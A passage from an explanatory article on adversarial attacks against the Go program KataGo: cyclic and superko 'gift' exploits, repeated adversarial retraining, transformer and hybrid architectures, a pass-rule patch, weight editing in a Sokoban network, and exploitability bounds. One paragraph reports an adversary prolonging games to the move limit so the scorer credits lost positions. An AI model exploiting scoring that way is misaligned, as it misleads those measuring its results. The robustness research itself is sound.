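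This explanation has to account for why KataGo continued to lose to new cyclic attacks after much more of this training. Wu's answer is that there are a huge number of different fights involving loops. The loop may be large or small, may have a big eye, a small eye or none, and may be racing against another group outside. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. Self-play covers similar fights without loops fairly well, but the network doesn't apply enough of what it learns from them to fights with loops. An adversary then needs to find only one or two of the remaining gaps.

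I think the most convincing explanation is that the network doesn't learn to handle loops because they are rare, while its design affects how badly it misjudges them. Self-play may contribute by keeping loops rare and letting both sides share the same mistake. None of this establishes what the network computes. Ju and colleagues displayed which points their mixed network attends to, and in a game with a cyclic group, one part of the network attended only to white stones that would survive to the end. This is suggestive, but they didn't alter the attention to see whether the network's judgement depended on it.

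### The superko error behind the gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve loops. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one in return, but the rules forbid the recapture. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

The rule involved, superko, forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which prevents players from repeating the same captures forever. In the gift attack, KataGo adds a second stone next to one already in danger, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo can't capture that stone in return, because the board would then look as it did before the gift. In the meantime, the adversary has brought one of its dead groups back to life.

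This mistake is surprising because KataGo trained under superko rules and has an input channel that marks the moves they forbid in the current position. But when KataGo chooses whether to give up the stones, the recapture isn't yet possible, so the channel doesn't mark it. The network has to predict that the recapture will be illegal two moves later.

Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the superko rule. He thinks the network has overgeneralized and treats the dangerous shape as harmless. The version of the rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes arise fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. Older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so training against cyclic attacks probably didn't create the problem.

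Wu's test shows that the network does not account for the rule, but not which part of the network is responsible. As in the explanation for cyclic groups, he attributes the error to a shortcut that works in almost every training game but fails in a rare exception. According to Wu, the gift attack relies on a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which search can correct much more easily than a cyclic trap.

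## Repairing the weakness by training on attacks

KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training in December 2022, the month the attack appeared. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo through nine rounds of training against cyclic attacks. KataGo learned to beat the attacks it trained on, usually quickly and with little compute. But each time, researchers trained a new attack and KataGo lost to it.

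### Starting self-play games from cyclic positions

KataGo plays most of its training games from an empty board. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Online players then found other cyclic shapes that KataGo misjudged. According to Tseng and colleagues, adding these to the starting positions raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent.

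KataGo plays both sides of these games, and the training is otherwise unchanged. Suppose a game starts with Black's loop almost surrounded but still possible to save. If the search finds White's capture, the policy network learns to defend the loop as Black and attack it as White, and the value network learns from the result that the loop was in danger. This works only if one side sometimes attempts the capture. That rarely happens in ordinary self-play, but starting close to the capture makes the search much more likely to find it.

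Choosing the positions required some understanding of the fault, because somebody had to look at lost games and recognise that the loop mattered, rather than, for example, the adversary's odd moves near the edge. But this only describes how KataGo loses, which a good player can work out from game records. The activation study by Wang and colleagues can't have guided the choice of the first positions, because two of the networks it compared had already trained on them. Wu didn't publish his idea about double-counting until 2023, though he may have had it earlier.

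The idea that the network counts the same liberties or eyes twice could have helped in choosing training positions. If it is correct, the positions should include loops of many lengths. They should also include safe loops, or the network might just learn to treat every loop as in danger.

The new training eventually stopped the original adversary from winning, although the adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had received five months of the new training. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Retraining took about 1,155 V100-days, roughly half the computation of the original attack.

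### New attacks on KataGo's later networks

Tseng and colleagues repeated this test on two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on cyclic positions for 12 and about 17 months. They used the same attack method and gave the adversary 600 visits per move. The last column of the table compares all the computation that went into each attack, including the earlier adversaries it was developed from, with the computation used to train the KataGo network.

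| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger loops | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger loops | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

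For the gift attack, the researchers wanted to avoid loops, so they started from a version of the original adversary saved before it had settled on them. They trained it against KataGo at 4 visits, then gradually raised that to 512. Partway through, the adversary learned to prolong games to the 900-move limit with ko fights, in which the players keep retaking single stones. The software then scored the board as it stood, so the adversary might get credit for a position it would have lost by playing on. When the researchers counted these games as losses for the adversary, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty brought it to zero.

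The finished attack exploits KataGo's superko error. At 512 visits, the December network is well above human level, yet it lost nine games in ten to the attack. The error is unrelated to loops, so training on cyclic positions could hardly have prevented it.

For the new cyclic attack, the researchers started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained. They updated its opponent as KataGo's developers released new networks between August and December 2023. The resulting adversary builds almost the same shape inside the loop every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had removed many other ways of attacking it.

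Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. KataGo also learned to beat this cyclic attack faster than it had learned to beat the original one.

The researchers then took the retrained adversary of May 2023 and trained it against the May 2024 network for another 293 V100-days, about 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The new adversary makes KataGo form bigger, longer loops. The team stopped training because games against deeper search had come to require a lot of computation, but the adversary's win rate was still rising at that point.

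It also won games against older networks it had never trained against. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, compared with 27% for the attack trained specifically against that network. So KataGo already misjudged the larger loops in December, but the earlier attack hadn't found this weakness.

The researchers estimate that a human amateur would find a correct defence to the cyclic attacks virtually every time. The adversary's stones inside the loop have few liberties and can't escape, so KataGo could capture them before the adversary completes its own capture.

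### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions depended on somebody finding an attack and writing examples of it. Tseng and colleagues tried to avoid the hand-written examples by alternately training KataGo and an adversary, starting with KataGo's mid-2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

In each round, the researchers first froze the adversary and trained KataGo until its win rate against that adversary stopped improving. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its computing budget. The improved adversary became KataGo's opponent in the next round.

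The share of games against the adversary, 18%, is more than 200 times the 0.08% that Wu began with. In early tests, training on too little self-play made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and training on too much slowed its progress against the adversary. About 90% self-play data worked well. KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so 82% of the games provide the right amount:

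$$\frac{2\times 0.82}{2\times 0.82+0.18}\approx 0.90$$

Playing whole games against an adversary takes more games than starting from well-chosen positions, but it needs little human help because nobody has to know which positions matter. This makes it the clearest example here of repairing a weakness without understanding it.

In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played terrible Go, and KataGo remained easy to beat when it used very little search. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them.

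The defences took 282 V100-days for all nine rounds, while the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Some attacks made slow progress, and those from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against KataGo at 16 visits or more. The final adversary beat all nine versions of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits, although KataGo might have seemed secure after any of those three rounds.

This adversary won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against more than 512 visits. Together, it and every earlier adversary in the series used 26% as much computation as the final KataGo, whose total includes the attacks used to train it. The last round of attack alone took about 1,005 V100-days, or less than 4% of KataGo's total, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who already has the previous adversary.

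The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of games against the final version, a gap of roughly 115 Elo points. The games against adversaries may not be the only reason. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play training, including handicap games and Wu's mixture of quick and deep searches.

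### Attackers that saw only the final version

The adversary in this series was trained against every version of KataGo, which may have made KataGo easier to beat. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries without using the intermediate versions.

One of them started from the early adversary that had not yet settled on cyclic attacks, but it still found one. It won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo. It needed only about 500 V100-days of training to start winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original adversary needed against the undefended KataGo.

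This adversary gets KataGo to build a loop held together partly by bamboo joints, then surrounds it and threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo protects the joint by connecting its stones. This is usually a sensible response, but here it fills the loop's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole loop on the next move. KataGo could have saved the loop by making any of several captures instead.

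The other adversary started from the finished cyclic attack and learned to pass on its first few moves. As Black, it should lose at once if KataGo also passes, because White has the komi. But one of KataGo's settings made KataGo avoid passing, so the game continued. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Both attacks almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, where they won 4% and 5% of games respectively. But the adversary from the nine rounds won 59% against the same network at the same number of visits, so even with that much search the network was still vulnerable to strong attacks that the two new adversaries had failed to find.

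More training might have helped the adversaries, though it is hard to tell. Progress had slowed for both by the end, but the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for several hundred V100-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The starting point may also matter, since an adversary that started from a copy of KataGo's own network made no visible progress in 50 million training steps, while others had begun to improve by then.

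### What the training improved

Both repairs made KataGo harder to beat, particularly when it searches deeply. The original attack won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo at ten million visits. The defended networks lost less often even at 65,536 visits, where the best attacks won 56% of games against the May 2024 network and 42% against the final network of the nine rounds. These two figures don't show which repair was better, because the attackers also differed.

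Tseng and colleagues also compared this with how much extra search KataGo needs to beat itself. They played each defended network against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits, and measured how quickly the network's win rate rose as it searched more. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy. These adversaries are far weaker players, so a program that could easily correct its mistakes by searching would need much less search to beat them. Extra search helped much more against the gift attack and the bamboo-joint attack.

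Training an attack from scratch that works against deep search probably also takes more compute than before. The original adversary took 2,223 V100-days and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The final adversary of the nine rounds took 7,337 V100-days, counting all its predecessors, and won 59% at the same setting. But most of that compute is needed only for the first attack. The attack on the May 2024 network took only 293 V100-days because it built on an adversary that was already trained.

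### Why the lessons did not carry over

Every adversary in the nine rounds won by capturing a loop, but the details changed. In the first round, the adversary kept a small living group inside the loop and got KataGo to include an eye in its own group. In the second, the inner group was very large. From the fourth to the sixth, the adversary claimed territory first and let KataGo invade it, so that KataGo closed the loop by cutting off a small group at the edge. In the seventh and eighth, the inner group contained kos, points where the two sides could keep retaking single stones. The last adversary tended to form a small diamond of stones surrounded by a square of KataGo's stones.

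These differences hardly matter to a human, but KataGo started losing again with each new variation. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learned does not generalise smoothly between variations.

The later attacks generally worked against earlier versions of KataGo too, so each repair probably fixed some weaknesses and left others that had been there from the beginning. If KataGo had learned to treat a loop like any other group, it should have resisted the next variation without further training.

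But researchers can't tell from win rates what the network learned instead. It might have learned a separate rule for each variation, or improved one general judgement that still fails in unusual cases. Separate rules would require training on examples of every important variation, while a few well-chosen contrasting examples might be enough to correct a general judgement. Researchers could investigate by comparing activations across the nine versions and checking whether changes that help with one kind of loop also help with others. As of December 2026, no such comparison appears to have been published.

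Another, simpler explanation is that nine variations were too few. The attacks took an average of 568 V100-days each, so a hundred would take about 57,000, more than the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. Because KataGo needs so little compute to learn to beat each attack, the researchers think that training on a large enough collection might repair it completely, but nobody knows how large that collection would have to be.

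They suggest looking for ways to produce attacks with less computation. One option is latent adversarial training, which alters the network's activations during training to imitate the effect of an attack, so nobody has to search for a game that produces it. Understanding the network could be particularly useful here. If researchers knew which activations lead it to misjudge a doomed loop of stones as safe, they could target those instead of altering activations more or less blindly. This remains untested on KataGo.

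### Training against many opponents

Another approach is to replace ordinary self-play with training that exposes the program to unusual strategies before an attacker finds them. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go means a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training only approximates those forms, and the cyclic attack shows that the approximation can leave a serious weakness.

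Tseng and colleagues suggest a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which keeps a whole population of programs. At each step, it works out how well the programs do against each other and chooses a mixture of them that is hard to exploit. It then trains a new program to do as well as possible against that mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i \sigma_i\,u(\pi,\pi_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is a program already in the population, $\sigma_i$ is its share of the mixture, and $u(\pi,\pi_i)$ is the average result of program $\pi$ against $\pi_i$. The new program joins the population, and the process repeats.

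Rock-paper-scissors shows why training against varied opponents can help. A player who trains only against its latest opponent learns to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again, and never settles, while one who has to face all three learns to mix them equally. Perfect play in Go doesn't require mixing, because neither side has hidden information. The advantage in Go would be a wider range of opponents, some of which might try to capture a loop of stones.

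The nine rounds already partly resembled PSRO, since KataGo trained on games against all the earlier adversaries. PSRO would also set how much weight to give each adversary. But it would still require training every new one, which took by far the most compute in the nine rounds.

DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, is instead trained with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy, which is updated from time to time. This discourages the endless cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors and pushes the program towards an equilibrium. Stratego has a far larger game tree than Go, so the method can work in large games. It is unknown whether it would also remove rare blind spots.

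The researchers also mention defences that keep learning while an attacker is training against them. This could work for a program that people can play only online, because its owner can watch for repeated losses and respond. It would help KataGo little, since anyone can download a network and train an attacker against that fixed copy.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* only proposed these approaches. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a Go program of KataGo's strength with PSRO or DeepNash's method and then tried to exploit it.

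### KataGo and human players in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match in South Korea. The terms favored Shin, which is easy to miss in headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. He started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in China's Yangcheng Evening News. He had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns.

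Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points after choosing the Flying Dagger, the opening that Go programs have sometimes misplayed. But the newspaper describes his aim as settling a large part of the board early, so that KataGo would have less room to catch up. He won the last game by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, describes it as a contest over territory without fierce fighting, in line with Shin's plan to avoid battles.

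Neither account mentions a captured loop or anything else resembling the cyclic attack. Shin seems to have won by playing excellent Go and protecting his lead, which was still impressive because KataGo had dominated earlier matches in which professionals received two stones. But Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to win this way, while the expert on Wang's team used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

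A month later Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that humans could now beat the strongest Go programs by playing dumb. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people had used a very weak program to beat strong ones, then discovered that humans could do the same by playing messy moves that the program passively follows. He added that this works even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, and that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

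His description closely matches the cyclic attack, including the weak program, the human imitators and the nine-stone handicap. He was probably talking about the same weakness, though the report includes no mention of loops. It also doesn't identify the programs or versions people had beaten, and it includes no game records, so his remarks are weak evidence about KataGo's newest networks. His claim about AlphaGo is plausible because other programs with similar designs have the weakness, but he can't test it on the program he played.

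KataGo's public training run was still improving its networks in May 2026, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*. Around the start of August, the project released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks play better with the same amount of search and misread complicated fights less often.

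Fewer misreadings in ordinary games would not show whether the networks can handle cyclic groups. KataGo's earlier networks became much stronger without losing the weakness, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable. A more useful test would be to train a new adversary against one of the 2026 networks and report its win rate at several visit counts. No such result appears to have been published as of December 2026, so it is unknown whether the current KataGo still has the blind spot.

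## Repairing the weakness by changing the program's design

Researchers can train KataGo on attacks without knowing why it loses, but to change its design they have to decide what to change. Some changes are based on little more than a description of the mistake, and others on a theory about the network's architecture. Researchers have gone further with a program for another game, editing the weights that produce its plans.

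### Inputs for ladders and liberties

This kind of repair has worked most clearly for ladders. The moves in a ladder are nearly forced, so ordinary code can play it out and determine who wins. KataGo's code does this and uses one of the network's input channels to mark the stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder. Wang and colleagues count such hand-made inputs among the features that protect KataGo from weaknesses of earlier programs. The repair required knowing that networks misread ladders and that code can read them correctly, but not how the networks misread them.

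KataGo's liberty inputs have not protected it as its ladder input has, since it still loses doomed loops. The ladder input gives the outcome of the chase, whereas a liberty count is only one factor in judging a fight. If the network errs when combining these factors, correct counts at the input can't prevent the error.

An input for loops would be easy to write, since a short program can find every group that encloses other stones. But it would show only that a loop exists, not whether the loop will die, and no forced line of play settles that. It would also need to cover loops held together by bamboo joints, which one of the later attacks used. The input might still help, because the network would only have to learn to judge loops, not detect them. It was not among the three defences Tseng and colleagues tested.

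### The rule against passing too early

The passing attack was also simple to diagnose, since KataGo was passing too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that, after the search, sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves left outside its own "pass-alive" territory.

A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it no matter how many moves in a row they played, and an algorithm from 1976 can identify such groups. An area is pass-alive territory if all the groups of its owner's colour that border it are pass-alive and at most one of its points is not next to such a group. The second condition stops the opponent from living inside, because any eye there would have to consist of points that don't touch the surrounding groups, and one such point isn't enough for two eyes.

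When KataGo's search favours passing but the rule forbids it, the next choice may be a pointless move inside KataGo's own territory. Enough of these moves would fill its liberties and lose the territory, so the patch also forbids moves inside pass-alive territory.

The patch stopped the passing adversary and also helped against some attacks the researchers had written by hand. One of these, called Edge, won almost half its games as White against the original KataGo, but none of them worked well against the patched version. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. With 2,048 visits each, the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original, a gap of just under 30 Elo points.

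The side effect appears in seki, the deadlock in which whoever moves first loses stones. Wang and colleagues give an example in which Black is winning and there is a seki in one corner. If either player fills one of two empty points there, the other can fill the second and capture. With 128 visits, the original KataGo passes as Black and goes on to win by 8.5 points. The patched KataGo isn't allowed to pass, so it has to fill one of the two points. It loses its corner stones and then the game by 25.5 points, a result 34 points worse than the original's.

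The adversary that learned to set up such positions lost to the original KataGo, which confirms that the patch had created the weakness.

The rule was too broad. KataGo's mistake was to pass when ending the game meant losing, but the rule forbids nearly all passes before the board is settled. A narrower rule could forbid a pass only when KataGo would lose if the game ended immediately. That should stop the passing attack and still allow the pass in this seki.

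### A Go program built on a transformer

No comparable rule exists for cyclic groups, because judging a surrounded loop takes skill at Go. Another approach is to change what the network can easily compute. If convolutions cause the double-counting that David Wu suspects, a network that can connect distant parts of the board directly should do better.

To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. It divides the 19×19 board into 100 patches, most covering 2×2 points. In each of its 16 layers, every patch can receive information from every other patch. The researchers kept KataGo's input features, including the one for ladders, and its output layers.

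The transformer trained only on games it played against itself, so it couldn't pick up the weakness from a convolutional network's games. The researchers started with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers, and trained each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it began playing its own. The whole process took 563 V100-days, about 3% of the computation used to train the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

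The transformer is strong, but it needs a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3974 with 65,536. KataGo's December 2023 network plays at about the same level with 64 visits. The transformer reached ninth place on the public server KGS and won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer or ELF OpenGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, similar to its results against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then retrained it against the transformer, gradually raising the transformer's search from 1 visit to 2,048. The retrained adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, 32 times the most search it had faced in training.

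Retraining took 409 V100-days, or 73% as much computation as the transformer's own training. That share is much larger than in the attacks on KataGo, mainly because the transformer took so little computation to train. The retraining used about a third as much computation as Wang and colleagues needed to retrain their adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network.

The attack isn't specific to transformers either. The retrained adversary was also very effective against a small convolutional network the researchers trained for comparison. Without computer help, the team's Go expert beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with his own cyclic attack. This was the easiest of the attacks he reproduced by hand.

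The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, which suggests that its weakness doesn't come from having too few layers. Even a network with access to the whole board may need many steps to follow a long chain of stones and determine whether it closes on itself. If 16 layers were too few for this, the transformer should do better on small boards, where chains are shorter.

The researchers also built an 11×11 position in which Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, the average fell to 1.7%, so the loop was causing the error, even on a board with about a third as many points as usual. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the original position fell to 6.5%, so more search could correct the error here. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a few extra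 layers wouldn't help, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

The transformer was also much weaker than its design allows. Another 16-layer transformer, which the researchers trained on games by KataGo's stronger networks, was an estimated 277 Elo points stronger at 300 visits. But more self-play seems unlikely to fix the weakness, because the transformer became vulnerable early in training and its losses to the two adversaries showed no sign of declining as it grew stronger.

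### ResTNet, a mixture of the two designs

Ju and colleagues kept most of the convolutions. Their network, ResTNet, inserts transformer blocks between convolutional ones and treats each point on the board separately instead of grouping points into patches.

Ju and colleagues chose the arrangement of convolutional and transformer blocks by testing six-block networks on 9×9 boards against four KataGo networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best mixture, which repeats two convolutional blocks and one transformer block, won 60.8%. Moving its first transformer block to the beginning cut its win rate to 43.9%. They take the drop as a sign that the network needs to process local patterns before it combines information from across the board.

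The 19×19 version of ResTNet shows the same pattern. The table compares it with the purely convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on the same human games.

| Test on 19×19 boards | Convolutions only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Games lost to the original cyclic adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Ladder outcomes predicted correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

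For the ladder test, Ju and colleagues froze both networks and added a probe to each, a small output trained to predict whether the threatened stones would escape. They tested the probes on 166,500 ladders from human games. Half the ladders in their data end in escape, so always giving the same confident answer would score about 50%. The convolutional network's probe did only slightly better, though the test also counted hesitant predictions as wrong. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses this information when it plays. KataGo instead calculates the answer in code and gives it to its network as an input.

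The improvement against the cyclic adversary varied widely across the 24 starting positions. The share of games lost fell from 70% to zero in one position and from 20% to 17% in another, a difference of one game in 30.

More importantly, Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet only against the original adversary and report no attack trained against ResTNet itself. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe against that adversary, until they retrained the adversary to beat it. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because ResTNet's games began with a loop already on the board and the transformer's began with an empty board. Still, ResTNet's 23.9% measures only its performance against one fixed attack, and a retrained adversary might do much better.

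Ju and colleagues suggest that self-play training could lower the figure further, since ResTNet learned only from human games. However, both networks that Tseng and colleagues trained by self-play became more vulnerable as they became stronger.

### What remains of the convolution hypothesis

The transformer's losses show that replacing the convolutions isn't enough to remove the weakness. Convolutions may still make it worse, as ResTNet's results suggest. Tseng and colleagues also found that their self-play convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than their self-play transformer did. They think transformers may be marginally more robust at a given strength.

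Wu could still be right about KataGo despite the losses. A convolutional network might count liberties or eyes twice, while a transformer misjudges the same loop for another reason. Similar losses can't establish a shared cause, though Tseng and colleagues consider one more likely.

The main problem with this repair is that a better architecture only makes the right judgement easier to learn. The network still has to learn it from training games, in which large loops rarely matter. A natural next experiment would be to train a mixed network on many cyclic positions and then train a new adversary against it. This would test whether the new design helps the network generalize from one kind of loop to others, which KataGo's convolutional networks have not done.

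### Editing the plans of a Sokoban network

A more exact diagnosis comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a convolutional network plans its moves in this game. Before each move, the network runs the same three layers three times, and it carries activations over from one move to the next. It has no separate search program.

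Researchers already had good evidence that the network makes plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they trained probes to read each box's future direction from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to alter the probes' output, the boxes' later movements changed too.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the network's plan directly from single channels. In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high activation at a square means it will push a box right from that square. After inspecting all 96 channels by hand, they identified 59 that hold parts of the plan and called them path channels.

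They then tested these labels. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%. The researchers also edited the channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked in 53.2% of attempts when they edited the channels for the player's own movements, compared with 20.7% when they used a probe.

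The network builds its plan one square at a time. Certain weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it. Walls produce negative activations, and the same weights carry these back along the path, which erases the dead end and lets another route replace it. When the researchers forced the activations at a wall to be positive in one level, the network tried to plan a path straight through the wall.

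This explanation suggested a way to improve the network. It had trained only on 10×10 levels, and larger levels can require longer paths. As a simplified picture, suppose each extension keeps a fraction $g$ of the activation, so that after $n$ squares

$$a_n = g^n a_0$$

where $a_0$ is the activation at the start. If $g$ is 0.8, about 17% remains after 8 squares but only 0.1% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises $g$ to 0.96, which leaves 29% after 30 squares. These numbers are made up, and the real network is more complicated, but they show how a modest change to the right weights could have a large effect on long paths.

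Taufeeque and colleagues tried this kind of change on a network that failed on a 16×16 level with a long zigzag path. When they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved that level and similar ones up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level, which has 16 times the area of the levels it trained on.

Larger levels also required a change unrelated to the diagnosis. The network's output layer works only on 10×10 levels, so the researchers replaced it with a small model that reads the next move from the activations. The unedited network could then handle levels two to three times the area of those it was trained on. Editing the weights let it handle much larger ones, though solving particular levels is weaker evidence than a high success rate on a large random set.

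This is still a good example of understanding leading to a repair. The researchers knew what the weights did, so they knew which ones to change and in which direction, and they didn't have to retrain the network's planning layers. But their goal was easier than repairing KataGo, because no adversary was searching for levels that would defeat the edited network.

### Obstacles to a similar edit in KataGo

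The two channels that respond to loops, M4 and K15, seem a natural place to try editing KataGo. None of the defences that Wang and colleagues or Tseng and colleagues tested targets them, probably because nobody knows whether the channels help cause the mistake or only reflect it. If they only reflect it, changing them might correct a few test positions but leave the fault in place.

KataGo's size makes it much harder to explain fully. The network that Wang and colleagues studied has more than 10,000 channels, even counting each block only once. Taufeeque and colleagues had 96 channels to inspect and still couldn't label 21 of them.

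An edit would also have to preserve KataGo's judgement in ordinary positions. Steering, for example, made Leela's chess network fail some puzzles it had solved before. KataGo's search would apply the edited network to thousands of positions for each move, so even a small loss of accuracy in common positions could outweigh better play in rare ones.

M4 and K15 also pose a practical problem because they belong to one network from mid-2022. By the end of 2023, KataGo's strongest network had a different design, and in May 2024 the project began releasing a larger one. Developers can reuse a collection of cyclic training positions for each new network, but they would have to find the right channels again. Retraining against a known attack also takes little compute, as Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds showed.

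A first trial of an edit would also take little effort. Researchers could measure the average change in channels M4 and K15 when a doomed loop is broken, using many positions. They could then apply that change whenever a simple program detects a loop on the board. If the channels help cause the mistake, KataGo's confidence should fall when the loop is doomed and stay about the same when it is safe. If this worked, the next step would be to train an adversary against the edited program.

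### When a diagnosis leads to a working repair

A repair doesn't always require a deep understanding of the network. KataGo's developers could add the ladder input without it, because code can calculate the right answer. The Sokoban edit required it, because the researchers had no simple rule for solving large puzzles and had to improve the network's own method. In both cases, the developers learned from the diagnosis what to change and in which direction.

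A repair also has to work in unusual positions, at least when an opponent can look for them. The rule against passing was correct in most positions, but an adversary found a kind where it was wrong. For cyclic groups, nobody has found a short calculation that determines whether a surrounded loop will live, or shown which activations to change. Until someone does, developers can choose a design that makes loops easier to learn, but they still have to rely on training to teach the network to judge them.

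## Testing a repair and what a guarantee would require

A successful attack shows that a repaired program still has a weakness, but showing that the repair worked would take a proof, not just a failed attack. Researchers have begun to build proofs from an understanding of how a network works, but only for networks far smaller than KataGo's.

### What attacks can and can't prove

Exploitability makes this exact. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each program plays Black in half of its games. A half-point in the komi rules out draws, so under perfect play the same colour always wins and each player averages 0.5. If $u(\pi,a)$ is the average score of program $\pi$ against opponent $a$, then

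$$E(\pi)=0.5-\min_{a}u(\pi,a)\ \ge\ 0.5-u(\pi,\hat a)$$

Here $E(\pi)$ is the program's exploitability, the minimum runs over every possible opponent, and $\hat a$ is any opponent that someone has trained. The program scores no higher against its worst-case opponent than against $\hat a$, so a trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability but not an upper bound, because a better opponent may exist that nobody has trained.

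Against the original cyclic attack, KataGo won 27 of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. If it played each colour equally often, its average score was 0.027 and its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. Allowing for luck in the 1,000 games, its true win rate could be as high as about 3.9%, so a cautious lower limit on its exploitability is 0.46. The balance of colours matters because one colour loses under perfect play, and even a perfect player would score zero if it always played that colour.

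The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games against the repaired KataGo of May 2023, so KataGo scored 0.53. The same formula then gives a lower limit of −0.03 on KataGo's exploitability, which adds no information because exploitability can't be negative. The result still counts against the repair, because the adversary plays Go far worse than KataGo and won nearly half the games. A useful test therefore has to report how weak the adversary is at Go and how much compute its training took, as well as how often it won.

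A second calculation shows that a failed attack proves little. The table gives the results Wang and colleagues reported for the May 2023 network, with 95% ranges calculated from the numbers of games.

| Attack | KataGo's visits | Games the attack won | Range for its true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 118 of 2,000 | 4.9–7.0% |
| Original | 1,600 | 0 of 400 | 0–0.9% |
| Retrained | 4,096 | 188 of 400 | 42–52% |
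| Retrained | 100,000 | 7 of 40 | 7–33% |

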